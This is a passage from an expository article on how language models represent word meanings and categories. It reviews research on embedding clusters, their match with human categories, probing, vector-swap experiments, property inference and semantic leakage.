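Layers also differ in how they represent a single word. *ICA Lens* (2026) traces the word "bank" through the layers of GPT-2 Small, using a short story in which the word appears four times. The method finds directions along which the model's vectors have an unusual spread of values, with a few very large ones. People then label each direction by reading the texts that score highest on it.

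Before the first layer, all four occurrences of "bank" have the same vector. Its strongest components have labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". The layers then separate the occurrences according to the text before them. After "Maya stopped at the", the vector gains components for finance and investment. After "sitting on the grassy", it gains components for water, for open areas and for crouching or sitting. The model represents a river bank as a mixture of things that belong to the scene, with no single component for it.

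The last occurrence is in the phrase "then a bank of earth", which comes just after a mention of a bank with counters and vaults. A person reads it as a river bank, but several of the strongest components are still financial. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector for "bank" cannot include information from "of earth".

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured this separation in three models, using pairs of sentences for words such as "bank" and "mouse". In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, the typical cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two uses of a word with unrelated senses, like "bank", was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late layers. But the next-token predictions computed from the same vectors kept growing further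 apart through the late layers. The other two models showed the same pattern.

Because of the scoring rule, vectors that are close can give very different predictions. Suppose two uses of "bank" end with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, -1), whose cosine similarity is 0.98. If the unembedding of "account" is (0, 2) and that of "erosion" is (0, -2), the first vector makes "account" about 55 times as likely as "erosion", and the second reverses that ratio. The cosine is high because the vectors share a large first entry, but that entry has no effect on the choice between these two words.

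Some of the sentences are a poor test of word senses. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so it can't have influenced the vector for "bank". The distance between that vector and the one for "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must come from the words before "bank". As a control, the researchers measured words that kept their sense in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the typical distance was 0.22 for the control words and 0.55 for the ambiguous words. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences for "bank" differ in much more than the sense of one word. Unrelated sentences that use "bank" in the same sense would be a fairer comparison.

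Scott and colleagues also moved vectors from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. In the early layers, the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence about a quarter to a third of the time. The match rose to between two thirds and four fifths in the middle layers for words like "bank", and to about 95 percent in the late layers. The late result is unsurprising because little computation remains before the model scores possible next tokens, so the middle layers are better evidence that the difference between the vectors affects what the model predicts.

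The static embedding of "bank" gives the layers a mixture of associations to start from. By the last layer, the vector at "bank" mainly has to produce the right scores for the next token, so it can be close to the vectors of other texts with similar continuations, whatever their last word. A model can therefore respond differently to two senses of a word even if its static clusters do not separate them, and a token's static neighbours are only a rough guide to how the model treats it in a particular sentence.

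## How far the clusters match human categories

Static embeddings leave out context, but they are the natural choice for comparison with human categories because people can say what a cat is without seeing the word in a sentence. Researchers can read the clusters and look for what their members share, or they can measure how well the clusters match categories that psychologists have already collected.

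### What is in the clusters

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, used k-means to divide the 50,265 static embeddings of RoBERTa into 200 clusters and read through every cluster. RoBERTa is a 2019 variant of BERT, trained to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. The clusters ranged in size from one token to 1,524.

The researchers set aside 74 clusters that contained only symbols and word parts or were very small. (Some of these had a theme too: one collected the endings of place names, such as "ville", "ley" and "ford".) Of the other 126, they considered 67 to be clear examples of grouping by meaning. Many of the rest followed capital letters, endings such as "-ing", or parts of speech. Here are some of the 67:

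| Researchers' label | Five tokens nearest the centre |
|---|---|
| Body parts | legs, knee, neck, thigh, muscles |
| Smell | smell, smelled, smells, scent, aroma |
| Medical terms | medications, medication, pharmaceutical, chemicals, bacteria |
| Cities | Chicago, Philadelphia, California, Boston, Toronto |
| Colours and flavours | orange, chocolate, wooden, purple, tomato |
| High register terms | esteem, terrorism, abortion, commerce, significant |

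The body-part cluster contains things of one kind, while the cluster of medicines and bacteria contains things that belong to one scene. The smell cluster contains both nouns and verbs, so part of speech can't explain the grouping. Some opposites, such as "sadness" and "excitement", share a cluster, but others, such as "horrible" and "fantastic", don't.

Spacing and capitalisation affect even these 67 clusters. RoBERTa has one token for a word that follows a space and another for the same letters without the space. First names fill two clusters, one for each type of token, and colours and flavours also fill two, one capitalised and one in lower case. The five tokens labelled "high register" all lack the space, which may be the main thing that some of them, such as "esteem" and "abortion", have in common. Labels like these depend on the reader, so a stricter test would mix random groups in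 with the clusters and see whether readers found themes in those as well.

Grindrod and Grindrod also ran a test that depends less on the reader's judgment, using ratings that psychologists had collected for thousands of words. For each cluster, they counted the words in each band of ratings and calculated how likely those counts would be if the cluster were a random sample of the rated words. They did the same for 100,000 random groups of the same size. A cluster passed if fewer than about 5 of these groups had counts as unlikely as its own.

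One cluster that passed has "horrible" and "terrible" near its centre. It contains 340 rated words, and 79 percent of them have a pleasantness rating below 4 on a scale from 1 to 9. Among all rated words, the figure is 18 percent. The results for all five properties were:

| Property | Rated tokens | Clusters that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (pleasantness) | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
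| Iconicity (resemblance of form and meaning, as in "boom") | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 10,574 | 36 |

Chance can't explain these numbers, because 1,000 tests at this threshold should produce a false positive in only about one in twenty such studies. Grindrod and Grindrod acknowledge that some of the results might reflect a property related to the one tested. The cluster of medical terms passed the taboo test, probably because it includes words such as "cancer", and Grindrod and Grindrod suspect that the iconicity results reflect the number of syllables. Two of the six taboo clusters also had only one rated token each.

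They also argue that grammar and word form alone could not produce such results. This argument is convincing for pleasantness but less so for concreteness, because adverbs grouped only by their "-ly" ending would still form a cluster with few concrete words.

The researchers conclude that a language model has a kind of lexical store, which holds information about meaning for each word. They present this as evidence against an analogue of "meaning eliminativism", the view that speakers need no stored word meanings because they can work out each time what a word contributes. Elman, whose network recovered the word classes of an artificial language, arguably defended this view about people in 2004. RoBERTa's static embeddings clearly do hold information about meaning. But supporting the further claim that models "still require a lexical store" would take a different experiment, showing that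 a model performs worse when this information is removed.

### More groups or fewer

The number 200 was the researchers' choice. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, used a method that does not fix the number of groups in advance. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours, gave closer links more weight, and searched for communities, which are groups with more links inside them than random linking would produce. The analyst still decides how many neighbours each token gets, and the number of communities depends heavily on that decision:

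| Neighbours per token | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert | 8 | 133 | 1,058 | 4,442 | 8,626 |
| T5 | 1 | 115 | 1,203 | 4,551 | 9,407 |
| Llama 3 | 7 | 23 | 844 | 6,044 | 32,535 |

Albert and T5 are older models from Google. With 100 neighbours, T5's whole vocabulary forms one community, while Albert's divides into broad groups such as names, adverbs and word parts. With 75 neighbours, Albert's names of people separate from its place names, which divide by country. With very few neighbours, the groups mostly follow word forms.

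Khatir and colleagues compared Albert's communities of names and places with outside lists. With 75 neighbours, the average precision was 0.81, so about four fifths of the members belonged. Precision does not count the names a community misses, so a small, pure community can score well.

The clusters also have some internal order. In the cluster of years from 1816 to 2021, 96 percent of the years were among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after.

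A token's closest neighbours are largely the same in different models. For tokens in both vocabularies, Llama 3 70B and T5 11B shared 64 percent of each token's three nearest neighbours and 47 percent of its fifty nearest. Spelling variants such as "dog" and "dogs" may account for part of this overlap. Even so, the small neighbourhoods can't be accidents of one model's training. The larger groups vary more with the model and the method.

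### Agreement with people's categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) compared clusters from more than 40 models with human categories. The 1,049 items, in 34 categories such as furniture, birds and clothing, came from three classic studies of the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. For each study, Shani and colleagues ran k-means on a model's vectors for the items, with k set to the number of human categories.

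The measure of agreement was adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance. Suppose the categories are {cat, dog} and {apple, pear}, and the clusters are {cat, dog, apple} and {pear}. A word's cluster then provides 0.31 bits of information about its category, out of a possible 1. But every other way of dividing the words into groups of three and one provides just as much, so the adjusted score is 0.

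Agreement was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for contextual embeddings at each model's best layer. The researchers obtained the contextual embeddings by putting each item into the sentence "This is a ...". However, a table in the paper's appendix gives static scores of only about 0 to 0.29 for individual models, and includes negative values for a related measure that can't be negative. The amount of agreement is therefore uncertain, though on average it was better than chance.

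Larger models did not have better clusters. In the same table, BERT-large, with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scores between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three studies. Llama 3.1 70B, with about 200 times as many, scores below 0.04. One reason may be that Llama splits the average item into more tokens than BERT does (2.2 compared with 1.7), and averaging the parts of a word captures its meaning poorly. This can't be the only reason, because Gemma splits items as little as BERT does but still scores lower than BERT.

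Shani and colleagues examined 57 versions of OLMo 7B saved at different points in training to see when the grouping forms. Agreement with human categories rose quickly over roughly the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and slowly after that. The layer with the highest agreement also moved from near the end of the network towards the middle. The early rise fits the theory that models usually learn broad contrasts first.

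Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, report much closer agreement. They gave Llama 3 70B definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defines, and then a new definition and an arrow. They recorded the model's vector at the last arrow, where the model would next produce the word. To classify an object, they averaged the vectors of the other objects in each category and chose the category whose average was nearest to the object's vector. With 24 examples in the prompt, this method correctly classified 90.6 percent of 962 objects in 23 categories.

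Classifying objects this way is easier than recovering the categories with k-means. People's labels determined which vectors went into each average, so the method only had to assign one object at a time to a category. The researchers also left out objects that belong to several categories, and a definition usually states what kind of thing it defines. FastText, an older set of static embeddings made without definitions, was still correct 77.9 percent of the time. This suggests that even static vectors of one category mostly lie in the same region, and that k-means misses many categories because it puts the boundaries between clusters elsewhere.

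The same vectors from Llama did worse on a task without category labels. People had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The vectors predicted 52 percent of their choices. Guessing would predict 33 percent, and the level of agreement between people sets a ceiling of about 68 percent. Errors were most common when people had chosen by colour or texture.

Agreement is also higher for specific categories than for broad ones. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, had 365 Italian speakers list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. The researchers then put the best-known examples of each into a sentence of the form "... are types of ..." and checked which category name made the sentence most probable for each of eight language models. The models were right 84 to 98 percent of the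 time when choosing among the 187 specific names, such as "fir", and 38 to 64 percent of the time when choosing among only 12 broad names, such as "plant".

The wording made the specific names easier, because many examples contain them, as in *abete di Natale* ("Christmas fir"). The test also measures the probability of phrases, so it doesn't contradict the finding that broad contrasts are strong patterns in the vectors. It shows that a model can have such a contrast in its vectors and still often fail to give the right broad name the highest probability.

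### Typical and untypical members

Human categories have better and worse examples. People consider an orange a very typical fruit and a squash a less typical one. Shani and colleagues tested whether models reflect this by taking the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, and correlating it with people's typicality ratings. (The captions of their results instead describe similarity to the centre of a cluster.) These are some of the correlations for static embeddings:

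| | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The match is weak, but closeness to the category's name is a doubtful measure of typicality. "Orange" is also a colour, which moves its vector away from "fruit" although an orange is one of the best examples of a fruit. Category names also occur in different contexts from the names of their members, for reasons unrelated to typicality. And in the geometry that Park and colleagues found in Gemma, all animal words have about the same dot product with the animal vector, so that vector can separate animal words from other words but can't rank them by typicality.

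Word2vec's higher scores show that the measure can detect some typicality, so the newer models' static embeddings probably reflect less of it. The models may still have the information, however. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a study by Heyman and Heyman (2024) in which ChatGPT rated typicality directly. Its ratings were comparable to human participants', with figures of 0.60 to 0.64.

Xu and colleagues also found graded knowledge when they tested one feature at a time. To compare animals by size, they subtracted the vector for an ant's size from the one for a whale's and measured where other animals fell along the difference. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the typical correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The weakest result was for the age of clothing.

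The Italian results are mixed. For each of the 187 things, Pedrotti and colleagues took the examples that came to people's minds most and least readily, and checked whether a model gave the first a higher probability as a type of that thing. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 73 percent of the time for things with up to five common examples and 61 percent for those with more than ten.

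When the models listed their own examples of a category, at most about a quarter of their top answers matched people's. Some of the answers that didn't match were still correct. The best-matching model listed German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, labrador and Siberian husky as types of dog, and three of these were in people's top five. Llama 3.1 70B listed 26 real orchids where people had listed five. But it also invented a "red California fir", and the models' answers for body parts included *piede di porco*, which is Italian for "crowbar" but literally means "pig's foot".

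### Whether models compress better than people

Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from their comparison. They argue that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance, while people keep less efficient categories that are more useful. They score a grouping by adding two costs:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how many bits of information a group label gives about which item it stands for. It depends only on the number and sizes of the groups. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The two are added together, with a weight β that sets the balance between them, and the researchers set β to 1. A lower total is better, and the k-means clusters usually had lower totals than the human categories.

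Human categories do not come with vectors, so the researchers had to calculate the distortion of both groupings from the model's vectors. K-means works by reducing this distortion. For a given number of groups, no human grouping can have lower distortion than the best grouping by distance in the model's space. The human categories could do better overall only if their sizes were uneven enough to reduce complexity by more than the increase in distortion.

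The four invented vectors from the first k-means example illustrate this: cat (5, 1), animal (4, 2), hospital (2, 4) and doctor (1, 5). K-means paired "cat" with "animal" and "hospital" with "doctor", which gives a complexity of 1 and a distortion of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A person who separates living things from everything else would group the doctor with the cat and the animal, and leave the hospital on its own. That grouping has a complexity of 0.81 and a distortion of 4.33, for a total of 5.14. The total is higher only because the vector for "doctor" is close to the one for "hospital" and far from the other two, so the person's grouping is neither mistaken nor inefficient.

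The total also depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying all four by ten would raise the distortion of the k-means grouping from 0.5 to 50 and leave its complexity at 1. The researchers made the clusters by running k-means. The model stores a separate vector for every token, so the clusters are not its own compression. The clusters' scores show that human categories don't follow the model's distances, but they don't show that models compress better than people.

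Across 13 models, the researchers found no significant correlation between L and performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (-0.20). So there is little sign that better compression scores come at the expense of ability, although 13 models are too few to rule it out.

Human categories sometimes score as efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky, in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, point out that human systems of colour names come close to the best possible trade-offs at many levels of complexity. They gave language models random colour-naming systems to learn and pass on repeatedly. The systems became more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 produced a range like the human one, while the other models settled on simpler systems. This supports the idea that many models simplify more than people do, but not that human categories are badly compressed.

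### Why a cluster is not yet a category

Even perfect agreement with human categories would not make a cluster a category. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whatever the data. It would divide even 50,265 random vectors into 200 groups. An analyst can check afterwards how compact the groups are, but k-means itself does not detect when the data have no clusters.

Membership in a cluster also depends on what else is in the data. If "volcano" is added at (12, 12) to the four invented vectors, the best division into two groups now leaves "volcano" on its own and puts "cat", "animal", "hospital" and "doctor" together. Adding "volcano" doesn't change whether a cat is an animal. People sort things at several levels, so one object can be an electric bike, a bike and a vehicle, but whether a bike is a vehicle doesn't depend on what else is being sorted.

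The procedure can't misplace a token, because a token belongs to whichever cluster has the nearest centre. "California" is one of the five tokens nearest the centre of the cluster that Grindrod and Grindrod labelled "Cities". A reader can say either that the token is in the wrong group or that the label should have been "North American places", and the vectors fit both descriptions. With a human category, only the first response is possible, because California isn't a city whatever the list is called.

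The error rates in these experiments all rely on a standard from outside the model. Xu and colleagues' method misclassified 9.4 percent of the objects according to human labels, and about a fifth of the members of Albert's name and place communities were wrong according to published lists. A cluster such as "legs, knee, neck" looks like a category because the reader already knows what is and isn't a body part. Closeness and membership coincide for most words, so the difference is easy to miss except in cases like playdough, which was grouped with the foods.

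Rosch's work suggests a defence of clusters. Prototype theory, which grew out of her work, holds that people organise categories around typical members and need not define them strictly. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people are often unsure about borderline cases. If people decide membership by resemblance to a prototype, then choosing the nearest centre is a fair model of what they do, and it is unreasonable to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

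The reply explains how people sort things but not how they correct themselves. Rosch's 1973 data include "bat" as a poor example of a bird, which it is if judged by resemblance. A person who learns that bats are mammals stops counting them as birds and concludes that the earlier answer was wrong, although bats look and fly as they did before. Under a nearest-centre rule, the answer changes only if the vector or the centres move, and the old answer is still correct for the old positions.

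Training adjusts the vectors to improve the model's predictions, and by that standard playdough is correctly placed among the foods. If a language model has a standard for what counts as food, it must lie in what the layers do with the vector, for example in whether the model treats playdough as something to serve for dinner.

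## Whether a model draws inferences from the clusters

A model whose static embeddings place playdough among the foods may still never suggest eating it. A cluster shows that vectors lie close together, but it affects the model's answers only if later computation uses what those vectors have in common. Researchers test this by changing the shared part of a vector and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

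### Information a model has and information it uses

Much of the evidence about classes in contextual embeddings comes from probes. A probe is a classifier separate from the model, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this separation a main limitation of the method. A probe's high accuracy shows that the vectors contain information about the class, but the model may not use that information.

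Suppose a model's last vector before a yes-or-no answer is (3, 2), and the unembeddings of "yes" and "no" are (1, 0) and (-1, 0). The scores are 3 and -3, so the answer is "yes". Suppose also that the second entry is positive exactly when the text is about an animal. A probe could detect animals perfectly from that entry, even though the entry has no effect on the answer.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test for such cases, which removes the information and looks for a change in the model's predictions. If w is the direction that the probe reads, the new vector is:

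h′ = h - [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

With w = (0, 1), the vector (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). The probe can no longer detect animals, but the scores are still 3 and -3. In a real model the same information may lie along several directions, so the researchers repeated the removal with a newly trained probe each time. They found that a probe could easily detect a property that was not important for the model's predictions.

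Removing almost anything from a vector can do damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore compares the damage with that from removing the same amount of random information, and checks whether putting the information back restores performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes removal from patching, which copies part of a vector from one text into another. Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the behaviour, and patching tests whether it is sufficient.

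The probe that recognised "is a" relations in Llama 3.1 8B has not passed either test. Diera and Scherp removed and inserted features linked to the relation, but they measured the effect on their probe, not on Llama's output.

Models with nearly the same clusters can also differ in how well they use them. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with versions trained further on images. Within each pair, the similarities between class vectors correlated at 0.95 or more. Most pairs also did about equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal. The models were then given a scene described in words, such as one with a dog on a surfboard, and asked whether it contained any mammals. The version trained on images did better in six of the seven pairs.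 Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't show which internal difference was responsible, but the arrangement of the class vectors is unlikely to be the cause because it hardly changed.

### If birds are daxable

Property inheritance is a more direct test of whether a model reasons from classes. A questioner tells the model that all members of a class have some unfamiliar property, then asks whether one member has it. If all dogs are "daxable", an invented word, then corgis should be daxable too. This answer doesn't appear in any text, so the model must infer it from the relation between dogs and corgis.

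It could do this in two ways. It could check whether a corgi is a dog, or only whether corgis and dogs are similar. Both give the right answer for corgis, so the informative cases are members that are unlike their class and non-members that resemble it. The similarity scores below come from vectors fitted to people's odd-one-out choices, in which "bird" is the average of the individual birds:

| If birds are daxable, are these? | Similarity to "bird" | Answer by membership | Answer by similarity |
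|---|---|---|---|
| eagles | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| bees | 0.92 | no | yes |
| penguins | 0.82 | yes | less likely than bees |
| cabinets | 0.08 | no | no |

A bee is closer than a penguin to the centre of the bird cluster, so any similarity cut-off that includes the penguin also includes the bee.

These scores come from *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* by Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), who put such questions to Gemma 2 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 2,016 true pairs of a class and a member, and as many false pairs. Half of the false pairs combined a class with the non-members most similar to it, and half with the least similar. They built the set twice, once with the odd-one-out vectors and once with vectors derived from text.

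When the researchers chose non-members by text-based similarity, the models preferred the correct answer for 84 to 90 percent of the pairs. With the odd-one-out vectors, the figure was 79 to 85 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models also usually answered "no" when the property changed between the two halves of the question, as in "birds are daxable" followed by a question about whether robins "have feps". This means they were not just answering "yes" whenever the two nouns were related.

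Similarity also affected the models' answers. On average, they gave "yes" a higher probability for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones, among both members and non-members. But the average was mostly above one half for members, even those unlike their class, and seldom above one half for non-members, even those that resembled the class. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which on average accepted the similar non-members in the odd-one-out set. A rule based only on similarity or only on membership would not produce this pattern.

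### Swapping part of a vector

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the vectors that determines these answers. Their method takes two questions, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base's internal vector with the same part of the source's:

new vector = base + P(source - base)

P keeps the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace, a set of directions, and discards the rest. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the base is (3, 2), the source is (-4, 5) and the subspace is the first entry. The new vector is (-4, 2), so the answer changes from "yes" to "no" while the second entry stays the same. In a real model, training finds a subspace where swaps produce the predicted effect as often as possible. For example, if the base question is about birds and cabinets and the source question is about birds and robins, the swap should change "no" to "yes".

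Swaps worked well at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and between layers 10 and 20 in the larger Gemma. They worked poorly at the first noun, which makes sense because the model reads from left to right and has not yet reached the second. A powerful enough search could find an effect almost anywhere, so the researchers also trained the search to produce the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". The swaps from this control always did worse.

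The best subspaces did less well on the hard cases, the untypical members and similar non-members:

| Source of the similarity scores | Swaps with the predicted effect, all types of pair | Hard cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 86 to 90 percent | 81 to 85 percent |
| Odd-one-out choices | 80 to 85 percent | 63 to 67 percent |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. The subspace clearly carries both, but "fundamentally" is harder to justify. The researchers scored each swap against the correct answer, so a swap that faithfully transferred a mistaken judgement would count as a failure, and similarity already explained many of the models' mistakes without any swap. The search may also have missed a subspace that separates the two better.

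The researchers also tested whether the models' answers depended on the direction of the inference. A property of all birds must belong to robins, but a property of robins need not belong to all birds. When the researchers reversed the true pairs, the larger Gemma switched from "yes" to "no" in 49 percent of cases and the other models in 24 to 38 percent. Staying with "yes" isn't always a mistake, since a person who learns something new about robins might reasonably guess that it applies to other birds. With a differently worded prompt, the smaller Gemma's figure rose from 24 to 55 percent.

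The swaps give clearer evidence. The researchers took swaps at the second noun that had turned "no" into "yes" and tried them on the reversed questions. The swaps had the same effect in only 7 or 8 percent of cases in the larger Gemma, compared with 71 to 77 percent in the smaller one. So the subspace in the larger model depends on which noun is the class and which is the member, and closeness between vectors cannot provide that information.

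In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) used the same kind of swap on a newer model, Qwen3 8B, and kept only questions the model had answered correctly before the swap. They also checked what else the swap changed. If the part of the vector for "Amsterdam" that represents its class is replaced with the corresponding part from "Australia", the model should complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" but still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands.

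The best swaps covered four adjacent layers. For questions about what something is an instance of, they produced the new class in 58 percent of cases and preserved the other facts in 76 percent. For questions about which broader class a class belongs to, the figures were 54 and 59 percent. These are the best results from many layers and settings, but the task is harder than answering "yes" or "no" because the model must produce the right class name. Swaps tended to work better for airports, countries and currencies than for food and materials. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model mixes an object's class with other facts about it or their methods are too imprecise to separate the two.

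### Categories that no sentence names

In all these experiments, the models had already been trained on a lot of text about birds and cities. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, instead invented the categories. They made up eight things, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and arranged them in a tree with two halves, each containing two pairs. They then wrote sentences describing each thing's properties, without naming any category. Things in the same pair shared the most properties, and things in different halves shared the fewest. The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, where they made up about 2 to 4 percent of the tokens.

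In training, one member of a pair also received a property that its partner never had. For example, the training text included "bisder chubbles bragely" but never said this of bisder's partner, ruper. After training, the models gave "ruper chubbles bragely" a higher probability than sentences that gave ruper a property of something outside its pair. This preference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. In OLMo 2 1B, clustering the internal vectors recovered the whole tree after training but not before.

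Shared properties therefore cause a model to extend new properties within a group. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the clusters to do this, because the researchers changed the text and not the vectors, and the shared properties could produce the clusters and the inferences separately. It also can't separate the effect of category membership from that of similarity, because the members of a category in the text are always the most similar things. There are no cases like penguins, which are birds but differ from most birds, or bees, which fly but aren't birds.

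Given the same amount of text about the invented things, larger models showed a weaker preference. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise each fact quickly and so have less need to group the things, and the larger Pythia models did memorise faster. A prompt can also easily override the grouping. When sentences in the prompt implied a different grouping from the one in training, two models with about a billion parameters each came to follow the prompt as the number of these sentences grew.

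Inferences also depend on how a sentence states the property. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeats a 2002 experiment with models that accept images. In the original, people learned that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have a new property, then decided whether a particular bear has it. Adults and children from the age of four extended the property most readily after "all bears" and least readily after "some bears". Two of the ten models reliably passed preliminary tests on recognising objects and understanding "all" and "some", and both showed the same order as people. The association between the word "bears" and a picture of a bear is the same in all three versions, so it can't explain the difference.

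### Koalas and eucalyptus

Association does mislead models when the prompt leaves the answer open. Given "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* An irrelevant word in the prompt biases the answer towards words associated with it.

They wrote 109 such prompts and paired each with a control that lacked the irrelevant word, such as "His favorite food is". For each pair, they checked which of the two answers was closer in meaning to that word ("koalas" in this example). If the word had no effect, the answer to the full prompt would be closer half the time. Across 13 GPT and Llama models and three automatic measures of closeness, it was closer 61 to 86 percent of the time. Even a slight shift towards the word counts in full, so a rate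 of 75 percent doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers were absurd.

The automatic measures themselves rely on vectors that group words by context, so they might score answers as close when people would not. To check this, two people who did not know the study's purpose judged answers from two of the models. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, their judgements gave a rate of 67 percent, somewhat below the automatic figures of 71 to 77 percent. The effect also appeared in Chinese and Hebrew. In Llama models it was usually stronger after training to follow instructions, perhaps because such training rewards more specific answers.

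Idioms are the most revealing examples. In one prompt, a woman gave a man "the green light" for a project, and he later sent out invitations in a coloured envelope. GPT-3.5 made the envelope bright green. Nobody in the story has any connection with the colour, so the model can't have inferred it from a fact about them. The usual associations of "green" affected the answer even though the prompt used the word in another sense.

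The koala example is less clear, because a model might be inferring that the person loves everything about koalas. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation by making the second sentence about a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still showed leakage, and four showed more than when both sentences were about the same person.

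The same thing happens with gender stereotypes. Chen and colleagues compared "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" with "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and measured which pronoun four of the models would use next. Across many stereotyped places and activities, direct involvement multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2 on average, and being nearby by about 1.9.

This rules out the profile as a full explanation, but another remains. Writers usually put related sentences together, so text that mentions koalas is more likely to mention them again, regardless of who likes them. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) raises the possibility that leakage helps to keep a text coherent. Nothing in the prompt determines what Michael eats, so a weak association can affect which of thousands of foods the model chooses. The daxable questions do have a correct answer, and in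 those, membership usually outweighed similarity. Leakage is therefore good evidence that associations affect the output, but weaker evidence that they override what a model has learned about classes.

Leakage persists in later models. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* found more of it in larger models. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that a word a model is told to hide still influences the themes of its stories, sometimes enough for another model to detect. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found that irrelevant emotional wording affects the tone of answers, and that suitable instructions can reduce the effect. The most capable model that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was more than a year old when they published, so their rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

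### Robins and penguins

Similarity also influences people when they reason about classes. In *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, Sloman (1998) found in five experiments that people do not consistently apply the principle that a category's members inherit its properties. As Rodriguez and colleagues recount, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Sloman concluded that people may compare categories for similarity instead of consulting a stored taxonomy.

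A similarity effect in a model therefore does not prove that the model lacks categories. A person who hesitates over penguins can still say that a penguin is a bird, so they have the category even if they do not use it in every inference. Similarly, the models that Qin and colleagues tested answered direct questions about class membership well but did not always apply the same relations to a described scene.

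It is unclear how far the resemblance goes, because Sloman's experiments did not test non-members such as bees or bats. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that membership might determine whether people extend a property at all, while similarity affects how confidently they do so. People would then hesitate over penguins but firmly reject bees. If an experiment confirmed this, Llama 3's readiness to accept similar non-members would be a real difference from human reasoning. If people also hesitated over bees, the model's errors would count much less against it.

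## Why the clusters are hard to describe in words

If the associations in a model's vectors can turn an envelope green, it would help to know what each cluster stands for. One phrase is enough to describe "legs, knee, neck", but for many other clusters, a person can read every member and still find no word that fits. This is partly because of the vectors and partly because of the words that people happen to have.

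### Coordinates have no fixed meaning

The obvious way to describe a vector is to explain what each of its numbers measures. The four invented vectors seem to allow this, because the first number is high for "cat" and "animal" and the second is high for "doctor" and "hospital". Rotating all four by 45 degrees around the origin gives new numbers:

| | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (5, 1) | (2.83, 4.24) |
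| animal | (4, 2) | (1.41, 4.24) |
| hospital | (2, 4) | (-1.41, 4.24) |
| doctor | (1, 5) | (-2.83, 4.24) |

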